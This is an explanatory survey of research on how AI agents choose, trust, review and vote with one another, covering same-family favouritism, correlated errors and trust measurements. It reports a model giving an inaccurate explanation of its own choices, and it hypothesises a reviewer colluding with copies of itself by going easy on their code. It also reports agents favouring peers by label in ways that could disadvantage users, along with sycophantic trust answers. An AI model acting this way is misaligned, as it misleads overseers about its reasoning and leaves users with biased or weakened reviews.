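# How AI agents choose and trust one another

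## What trust and choice mean between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with a task and the means to act on it, such as software tools, a message channel or a vote. Many agents now hand tasks to other agents, check their work, weigh their answers and sometimes vote with them. Researchers have begun to ask whether an agent favours another that runs on the same model, or on a model from the same developer, and whether any favouritism comes from the shared model itself or from the agent being told about it.

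Suppose an orchestrating agent, which splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents, is running a small software job. It has written some code and must pick one of three agents to review it. Agent B runs on the same model as the orchestrator, and agents A and C run on models from two other companies. The orchestrator picks B.

An observer can infer very little from that pick. B may be the best reviewer of the three. B's writing may be easy for the orchestrator's model to follow, or the orchestrator may have seen the name of its own model in B's profile. It may also have tried B first by chance, received a decent review and never tried the other two.

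### Where agents choose other agents

Delegation is the clearest case of an agent choosing whom to trust. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to a repeated choice between two peers. In each of fifty rounds, an agent gives an arithmetic question to one of them and then learns whether the answer was right. One peer is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent has to work this out from their past results.

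AI agents already review each other's work routinely in software. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) mentions AI reviewers that comment on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by other AI systems, and experimental swarms in which dozens of agents review one another's work over a shared forum. In a debate, agents exchange answers and each decides whether to keep its own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reduces this to a single step, in which a model reads seven peers' answers before giving its own. Agents can also vote when a group needs one decision. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of nine to twenty-five agents elected a leader by ballot.

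Agent marketplaces are starting to let a coordinating agent choose its own collaborators, according to *Not Birds of a Feather* by Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026). In their experiment, a host agent must pick one of six candidates. They point out that this choice comes before any teamwork. Benchmarks that test fixed teams can't reveal whether hosts systematically pass over some kinds of agent, because the experimenter has already picked the team. The people who use the agents can lose out too. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent gives less credit to customers whose agents run on another company's model.

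### Selection, endorsement and reliance

"Choosing" an agent can mean several different acts. Selection is picking an agent for a task or as a partner. Endorsement is an act that supports another agent or its work, such as a vote, a high rating or a recommendation. Reliance is acting on another agent's answer or work without checking it. The orchestrator could select B without relying on it, by testing every comment B makes. It could also give A's review a high rating and then not act on it. Conformity is narrower still, because the agent must have had its own answer and dropped it for the one its peers gave. Soffer and colleagues therefore ask each model the question alone first, and count only the trials in which it abandons that answer for the peers' wrong one.

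Trust between AI agents means behaviour that an outsider can count. Trust between people usually includes a feeling, but the term as used here doesn't imply that an agent feels anything. Choi and colleagues ask which peers to trust, and answer by counting which peers received the question in each round. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gives a model the past records of four peers and scores how often it identifies the most reliable one, so guessing would score 25%.

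One reason to describe only behaviour is that the same act can have different causes. An agent that gives computing resources to a struggling peer may be responding to the peer's situation, or it may treat the gift as a step towards a larger goal of its own. Cassel and colleagues, who study whether models act considerately towards other models, therefore claim to measure only "apparent" regard. An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong. In one of their settings, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, usually cited efficiency to explain its generosity to peers labelled as Claude, although the label was what changed its choices.

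Calling a choice biased also requires some idea of what an unbiased choice would have been. Self-preference means rating one's own output higher than its quality warrants. Same-family preference means favouring agents or outputs from one's own model family more than their quality warrants. If B is the best reviewer, picking B shows neither preference. Cassel and colleagues allow that a model may have good reason to trust a model from its own family, since the two are likely to reason alike. That argument fits code review poorly, because a reviewer that reasons like the author may well miss the author's mistakes.

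Experiments control the quality of the candidate agents in different ways. Choi and colleagues fix each peer's success rate in advance. Wang and colleagues tell the host that all six candidates have the same capability, tools, speed and cost, and make this true by running them all on one model. A real marketplace has neither control, which is a large part of why choices made there are much harder to interpret than choices made in an experiment.

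### Four ways of being the same

So far, the phrase "the same model" has been too imprecise. B could resemble the orchestrator in at least four ways, and it could resemble it in some of these ways but not others.

B could be a copy, with the same trained weights (the numbers that make up a model) but a different prompt. A copy may behave differently because its instructions, tools and conversation so far will differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the host and candidates are copies in this sense. They all run on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differ only in a short personality description, so a difference between models can't explain whom the host picks.

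B could run on a related model. Two models are related if they belong to the same family or share a base model, training data, or a teacher model whose outputs helped train them both. A model family is one developer's line of models, which usually share an architecture and much of their training data. Models from rival companies can also be related, even if their brand names don't show it.

A third way agents can resemble each other is in their writing style. Del Giudice and colleagues measure this by taking the messages one agent wrote and computing how probable they are under another agent's model. They add up the logarithms of those probabilities and divide by the number of characters, so that long messages don't count for more. A high score means the text is roughly what the second model might have written. Agents with the same model tend to write in a similar style, but someone could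 rewrite B's review in a different voice without changing B's model.

Finally, B could share an identity label with the orchestrator. An identity label is whatever an agent is told about the family or group that it or a peer belongs to, and it can be false. Soffer and colleagues put their labels in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. One version names the model's own family and adds that some of the other participants are GPT models. Another says that the model is an AI assistant in a study with both AI and human participants. The simplest reads "You have been assigned to Group Blue", with Group Green as the alternative. Every peer's answer then arrives with a matching tag. Del Giudice and colleagues note that in working systems, such labels can reach agents through prompts, agent names or message headers even if nobody intends them to guide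 behaviour.

Wang and colleagues vary assigned personality, which fits none of these four very well. It works partly like a label, since the host reads a description, but it also changes how an agent writes.

An agent ordinarily cannot inspect another agent's weights, so the fact that the other is a copy or a relative can affect its choice only through something it can see, whether that is the label, the style, or the content of the answers. Most disputes in the evidence therefore depend on which kind of sameness a study varied. Soffer and colleagues change the labels around a wrong consensus, so their finding that a model responds to a "same-family" majority concerns what the model was told. When a model instead grades unsigned essays, some of them its own, only style and content can affect its grades. Two such studies could both be right even if they reached opposite conclusions about whether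 models favour their own kind.

Varying the real model and the label independently separates their effects. For the code review, this would take four versions of B: the orchestrator's own model under its true name, the same model under a rival's name, a rival model under its true name, and a rival model under the name of the orchestrator's model. Cassel and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the peers. Del Giudice and colleagues ran groups with no labels, true labels and shuffled labels, then repeated the labelled versions with colours in place of family names. In both papers, the label accounted for most of the effect. Style could still have an effect on other tasks, particularly those where an agent judges long pieces of text.

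### Ideas borrowed from the study of people

Homophily is the tendency to connect or agree more with similar others. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, finds it in marriage, friendship, work, advice and many other ties. The paper defines homophily as more frequent contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones, which leaves the cause open. People may like those who resemble them, or they may simply meet more of them. Among agents, an apparent preference for similar partners can be a preference for good ones. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues first record which candidates a host with no assigned personality picks. A "conscientious" host shows homophily only if it picks the conscientious candidate more often than the neutral host does and more often than the one in six expected by chance. The same check would help with the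 code review. If orchestrators running on A's and C's models also pick B, B is probably just good at reviewing.

The minimal-group experiment tests how little it takes for people to favour their own group. The psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced it in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (*Scientific American*, 1970). According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, a secondary account, he told 64 schoolboys in Bristol that he had grouped them by their estimates of the number of dots on a screen, but the assignment was random. Each boy then divided small sums between other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group, and could give nothing to himself. Tajfel and Turner explain in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) that the groups have no history, contact or conflict of interest. People still favoured their in-group (those with their own group label)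 over the out-group (those without it), although fairness also influenced them.

The allocation tables can distinguish between motives. Suppose one option gives 11 points to each side, and another gives 9 to the in-group and 5 to the out-group. The first is better for both groups, so the only reason to choose the second is to come out ahead of the out-group. Tajfel and Turner report that people cared more about the size of the lead than about their own group's total. In a later version, experimenters told participants that the groups were random and the favouritism remained, so a belief that group members were alike can't explain it. One objection is that mentioning groups hints at what the experimenter wants. Tajfel and Turner reply that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that one would still have to explain why this hint works so easily. The objection seems stronger for language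 models, which are built to act on the text of a prompt. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) adapts the design for eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, who play ten rounds of point allocation. In the original version of that task, an agent splits ten points between an in-group peer and an out-group peer and keeps none, so it loses no points by favouring its group.

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) presents the trust game, designed for pairs of strangers. An entry of the same name in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics sets out the rules. Both players start with $10. The first sends x dollars to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second returns y dollars. The first player ends with 10 − x + y dollars and the second with 10 + 3x − y. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first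 player who foresees this sends nothing, so both keep $10. If the first player sends everything, the pair has $40 to share instead of $20. The players are anonymous and play once, which excludes reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to send money. Thirty of the 32 first players still sent something, and the average was $5.16. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures reciprocity. These measures suit AI agents because they are sums of money and require no view about what the sender feels, but it isn't obvious that an agent has anything to lose when it sends imaginary dollars.

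### Two senses of social choice

"Social choice" can mean how people pick, follow and endorse one another, which psychology and sociology study. In economics and political theory, it usually means how a rule turns individual preferences or judgments into a group decision. This formal theory takes the ballots as given and studies the rule. Suppose three agents rank code reviewers A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reviewer is preferred by a majority to both of the others, and this would be true even if every agent had ranked them impartially.

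The leader elections that Del Giudice and colleagues staged involve both senses. An agent's vote is a choice of the first kind, and it could reflect a same-family preference. The rule for winning belongs to the second kind. A candidate needs at least three quarters of the ballots, which for nine agents means seven. In a group of three families with three agents each, two families voting together have only six votes. If every agent voted for its own family, a plurality rule could still produce a winner, provided that one family united behind a candidate and the others split. Under the three-quarters rule nobody would win, and the agents would have to keep voting until some of them voted for a candidate from another family or the rounds ran out.

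## What agreement between related models is worth

Under a three-quarters threshold, every ballot has equal weight. If five of nine voters are copies of the same model, it isn't clear that their ballots should count as five. Their proper weight depends on how much anyone learns when one copy agrees with another.

Similarity makes a peer easier to predict but makes its agreement less informative. An orchestrator that gives a vague instruction to a copy of itself can guess how the copy will interpret it, because the orchestrator would interpret it the same way. But if the orchestrator could have predicted the copy's answer, the answer gives it no new evidence about what is true.

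*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how closely a model repeats itself. In the study, 28 models approved or rejected about 1,550 items, including factual claims, maths solutions and short programs. Each model judged every item three times with some randomness and once without. Repeated runs of one model had a median error correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. However, all the runs used the same prompts, and copies with different prompts could be much harder to predict.

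### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an author makes a mistake in 20% of items. If a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, 4% of all items are still wrong after review. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and catches only 50%, 10% are still wrong. The catch rate that matters is the one for this particular author, because a reviewer that finds 80% of the mistakes in most authors' work could still miss half of those in work by a copy of itself.

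*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 Korean-language code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five mistakes in each. Two fresh sessions of the same model together found 64 of the 150 mistakes (42.7%), while one session plus a review by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). At the 20% error rate above, the first pair would miss errors in about 11.5% of items and the second in about 8.7%.

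GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 mistakes and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The same-model reviews also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 mistakes in three runs. Song has no raw output to check them against.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it, and it submitted the final program. Working alone, GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems. Claude repaired 26 of those drafts (79%), and GPT-5.5 repaired 21 (64%) when it reviewed its own work. These catch rates differ in the same direction as those in the worked example.

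The results for Claude's drafts were different. Claude failed only 10 problems, and each reviewer repaired 3 of them, so GPT-5.5, the unrelated model, had no advantage in catching mistakes. But GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs, while Claude broke 3. Review by GPT-5.5 reduced Claude's pass rate from 91% to 83%.

The worked example assumed that reviewers never spoil correct work. If an author has error rate e, and a reviewer corrects a share c of the mistakes and spoils a share b of the correct items, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b. When the author is good, most items are already correct, so even a small b can add more errors than the reviewer corrects. A reviewer with different blind spots therefore still has to be competent to help.

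### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical argument for asking more agents goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His theorem, the first and simplest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Suppose every voter has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters err independently. Then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that voters are independent when neither other voters nor any external factor influences them. Models that learned from the same text plainly don't meet that condition.

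Take five agents who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Five identical copies always vote together, so their majority is right only 70% of the time. If five models are partly independent, giving one shared answer in 60% of cases and voting independently in the rest, their majority is right 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.84 ≈ 75% of the time.

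Adding more agents of this kind doesn't help much. Even an unlimited number would be right only 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1 = 82% of the time, which is worse than five independent agents. Unanimity is also weaker evidence, because the five frequent copiers are right only about 73% of the time when they all agree, compared with 98.6% for five independent agents and 70% for one agent alone.

Li and Hai derive a similar limit for agents whose judgments share a common factor. If each agent is right with probability p and the correlation between their underlying judgments is ρ, a majority vote of infinitely many agents is still wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the vote is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

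Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's two main premises, that voters are independent and that they are competent, are in fundamental tension. An experiment with language models illustrates this tension. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated. On any one question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around their average, so the agents were independent in the required sense. But the average was often far from the truth, and on those questions the agents weren't competent. Across all questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91.

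Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate between the agents removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged, so their agreement afterward was almost no evidence that they had become more accurate.

### How often different models make the same mistake

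Using different models would solve the problem if their mistakes fell on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42% and 13%.

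Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, the developer effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

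Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to account for accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest value that difference could have, which is 1 minus the chance agreement. By this measure, too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

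Four studies compare models within and across developers more directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on a mixed set of questions and on a harder set. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce products. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared how four Claude and two Qwen models forecast events that happened after their training data ended. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had leading models from four developers choose the better of two responses. The studies use different measures of correlation, so the numbers below are comparable within a row but not between rows.

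| Error correlation | Same model, run again | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | – | 0.75 (Claude), 0.56 (Qwen) | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Li and Hai | 1.00 (median) | – | about 0.6 |

Replacing a copy with a different model makes a large difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, compared with 0.91 within the same model. Whether the replacement comes from the same developer matters much less. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs, and neither could Li and Hai after adjusting for capability. In smaller models, Hossain and colleagues found a family effect of −0.08 on one dataset and +0.19 on another.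 The larger gap in *SynthAVE* may be partly due to pairs that share a model and differ only in their prompts.

In one case that stood out, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

A common measure of this overlap is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their errors. It is the number of independent agents whose average error rate would vary as much as the group's does. For the five frequent copiers above, r is 0.6 and the effective number is about 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts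 it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent voters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on similar tasks and still found only about two effective votes.

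The difficulty of the questions explains only a small part of the gap between the actual majority and an independent one. Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that this explained 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. The models also shared a bias toward answering "contradiction", which accounted for half of the wrong answers on questions that all nine missed. However, the sentences were often ambiguous, so some of these errors may be a different but defensible reading that the models share.

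Averages over pairs can hide how often all the agents are wrong together. For example, three agents might face four equally likely situations: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each agent is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if they were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent agents. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 questions, but no vote among the models' answers could have been right on any of them.

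### Copyable voters

In an election among people, each ballot normally comes from a separate person with their own interests and judgment. A vote among AI agents doesn't guarantee this, since anyone who wants to win can start ten more copies of an agent.

Economists studied this problem before language models existed, because people can open several accounts online. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) surveys it for auctions, ratings and elections. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. Majority rule isn't, and neither are most of the obvious alternatives. Suppose a rule always names a single winner, treats options A and B alike, and lets A win by 3 votes to 2. If extra names never help, A must still win when a supporter of B adds one and makes it 3 to 3. But the rule would also let B win by 3 to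 2, so B must still win when a supporter of A makes it 3 to 3. A and B can't both win the same tie, so the rule can't be false-name-proof.

One rule that does pass is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin. Its drawback is that a single dissenter among a hundred voters turns the decision into a coin toss. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reviews more general results of this kind, with the added requirement that nobody does better by not voting.

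Charging for votes can help. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, prove that if every extra vote has a cost, the best false-name-proof rule for two options almost always picks the majority's choice in a large electorate. If voters can share the cost, the rule picks the majority's choice much less often. Since another copy of an AI agent can be very cheap to run, AI agents may be close to the case where extra votes are free and this remedy fails. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities*, instead proposes checking whether selected ballots came from different agents and discarding some of them if they didn't.

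It isn't clear what such a check should look for in AI agents. Five copies of a model that represent five customers serve five sets of interests, so each may deserve a vote on a question such as how to divide a shared budget. On a question of fact, such as whether a program contains a bug, their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's answer. Proof that the copies have different owners would justify counting them separately when dividing the budget, but it wouldn't make their agreement about the bug any stronger as evidence.

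Giving correlated agents less weight is a natural response on factual questions, but it can't add evidence the agents never had. The weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues' procedure used 100 trusted examples to choose between plain majority voting and more specialised rules, and it chose plain majority voting on all eight new datasets.

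### Whether copies have reason to cooperate

There is also an argument that correlation between copies gives them a reason to trust each other. It comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called the idea superrationality in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. The argument is usually set in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

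Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Under ordinary game theory, both players should therefore defect, which leaves them with 1 point each. Hofstadter replied that two players who reason identically will make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting, and both should cooperate.

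*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) traces the disagreement to standard game theory's assumption that each player treats the other's decision as independent of their own. Superrational players reject this assumption, but they don't believe that one choice causes the other. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains the link between the choices as the result of both players applying the same logic to the same assumptions. Hofstadter's argument seems right for two copies of a program that receive identical inputs and use no randomness, because one copy can't defect while the other cooperates.

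Language models usually choose with some randomness, which changes what the argument can show. Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate 90% of the time, and their random draws are independent. They will make the same choice 82% of the time, even though their draws are uncorrelated. A copy that defects on one occasion therefore still faces a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, so it can expect 4.6 points from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. The argument does work for choosing the policy that both copies will follow. If each cooperates with probability x, each can expect 1 + 3x − x² points, which is highest when x is 1. Only experiments can show whether real models cooperate with their copies.

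The players must also know that they are identical. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) accepts the argument for agents who are identical and know it, but says that it fails otherwise. An AI agent with only a label as evidence can't be sure that the other player is identical. Suppose the other player is a true copy with probability r, and otherwise an impostor that always defects. Cooperating is then worth 3r points on average and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate only if r is above one third. If the penalty for misplaced trust were bigger, the agent would need to be more confident.

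The argument is also weaker when the agents have different roles. *Superrational types* (2018) notes that its definition leads players to choose identical strategies, and it is unclear what that would mean for an orchestrator and the reviewer it hires. *Anthropic decision theory* adds that players in unequal positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so they have to negotiate.

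Even where the argument holds, users may not want copies to cooperate. The dilemma arises when one copy bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, not when both work for the same user towards the same goal. The buyer and seller may want their copies to compete. Similarly, a code reviewer that goes easy on its copy's code because it expects the same in return is cooperating in Hofstadter's sense, but the person who asked for the review is worse off.

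## How trust between agents is measured

An AI code reviewer that makes few comments on work by another copy of itself may trust that copy, but it may also be saving effort or missing errors because both copies have the same blind spots. The reviews look the same in each case. To distinguish trust from these other causes, researchers have asked agents how much they trust a peer, let them invest money with the peer, and measured how easily the peer changes their minds. They have also counted how often agents pay to check a peer's work and tested whether agents can identify the most reliable peer from a record of past answers.

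### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) measured trust between pairs of agents using questionnaires, investments and persuasion. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so the results can't show whether agents trust others running on their own model more than those running on different ones.

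The researchers first tried to make one agent trust the other. In some conversations, the partner made small talk for three turns, following one of eight sets of instructions. Other conversations opened with one of six friendly exchanges the researchers had written. They also changed the trusting agent's system prompt to describe an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration, and sometimes added small talk. None of these methods gave the agent real evidence that its partner was reliable.

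The questionnaire came from research on close relationships, and its 18 questions cover dependability, faith and predictability. After small talk, GPT-4o expressed much more faith in its partner, and Gemini 2.0 gave higher scores for both faith and predictability, while DeepSeek-V3's answers barely changed. These scores show how an agent describes the relationship, but the partner asked the questions ("Do I behave in a consistent manner?"), so a high score could just be a polite reply. Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.

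The investments followed the rules of the trust game, with budgets ranging from the usual $10 up to $100,000. Without trust-building, GPT-4o invested on average 79% of the smallest budgets and 71% of the largest, while Gemini 2.0 invested 58% and 33%. Trust-building increased investment mainly for Gemini 2.0 and reduced DeepSeek-V3's investments when the stakes were high.

In the persuasion test, the partner argued against whatever answer the agent gave by default. The test used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians, and measured the share of answers that changed. All the trust-building methods made agents significantly easier to persuade. Better arguments can't explain this, because each model saw the same argument for a given question in every condition. But Gemini 2.0 changed 78% of its answers to the contentious questions even with no trust-building,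 compared with 36% for GPT-4o, so a high rate may show only that a model changes its answers easily. The condition without trust-building also had no earlier conversation, and a neutral chat of the same length might have had some of the same effect.

Polite wording alone seems to have little effect on trust between agents. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested this in social-deduction games, where players try to work out who is secretly working against them. Making agents' messages blunter or friendlier changed other agents' trust in them by at most about 0.01 points on a ten-point scale.

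### When the measures disagree

The tests don't seem to all measure the same thing. Buyl and colleagues found that the questionnaire's correlations with the behavioural measures, investment and persuasion, were either weak or strongly negative. Small talk combined with a trusting system prompt increased persuasion the most but did worst in the investment games. Tests of the same kind, such as the two sets of persuasion questions, did agree with each other.

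These correlations compare trust-building methods, using scores averaged over the three models. They show that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a behavioural test, but they don't show that an agent that claims to trust its partner more will act on that trust less.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar gap between stated trust and choices. They asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. They then showed the models ten past predictions from each, with the outcomes, and had them bet on one. The better predictor was sometimes the human and sometimes the algorithm, but the models bet on the algorithm more often. They chose it 70% of the time when the task was predicting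 students' performance. The two tests weren't identical, because the models saw a track record only when betting. The main results also come from mid-2024 models.

The amount of money an agent sends in a trust game is not a pure measure of trust either. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) explains that the game captures a voluntary risk based on a belief about the other player. But an agent with a general habit of giving will also send money.

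In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) added controls for this. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that portrayed AI users either as helping others or as exploiting them, producing a "prosocial" and an "antisocial" version. In one variant of the game, the receiver could return nothing, so any money sent was a gift. In another, a random device with the same record as a human receiver set the amount returned. The researchers also asked each version separately how much it expected to get back.

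The antisocial version sent $0.08 of its $10 to a person and $7.19 to the device after seeing ten past exchanges in which the receiver had returned little. General stinginess would have reduced both amounts, so the difference must come from how the model treats a person's decision. It is less clear why a model would send that much to a device with such a poor record.

The returns that the prosocial and antisocial versions expected didn't fully explain how much money they sent. When the receiver was an AI user with ten generous exchanges on record, both versions expected to get about $15 back if they sent $10. Yet the prosocial version sent about $8.60 and the antisocial version $3.70. The questionnaire was misleading here too. The antisocial version reported less trust than the other trained versions, but it sent more money to strangers than the original model did.

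### Paying to check a teammate

When checking uses up resources, an agent that skips a check takes the risk that its peer is wrong. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies this choice in a cooperative survival game. Four agents, A to D, must escape by submitting a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other three parts, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself.

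In each round, an agent can pass, check a puzzle or submit a password. A check costs one of the agent's four coins and reveals the puzzle, which the agent then solves for itself. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random, so continuing to check is also dangerous. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

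A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script, so Chen can choose when it makes mistakes. Nobody tells A, B and C about these mistakes, so they have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong password.

Some models check their teammates' answers often, however those teammates behave. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The trust score is how much less the model checks with memory than without it. An agent that checks 60% of a peer's answers without memory and 35% with it has a trust score of 25 points. An agent that checks 20% without memory and 15% with it scores only 5 points, even though it checks less overall. An agent that never checks, whether or not it is able to, scores zero because its rate is the same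 in both conditions.

Chen tested six models and counted checks per game instead of percentages. The averages below leave out games in which D was wrong.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in game 1 | Share of checks aimed at D, without memory | Share aimed at D after its mistake in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
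| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, four of the models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini had a smaller drop, which Chen reports as statistically significant in one place and not in another.

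Most models developed less of this trust when D made a single mistake in the first game. Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking about as much as it did without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, made almost exactly the same number of checks whether or not D had made the mistake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their extra checks on D, while Claude Opus 4.6 spread them over the whole team.

To see trust break after it had formed, Chen made D answer correctly for three games and then fail in the next two. Opus's checks per game rose from 1.33 to 2.51, and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. Checking fell again as D resumed answering correctly, but within the eleven games of a run, most models didn't return to the level they showed with an always-reliable D.

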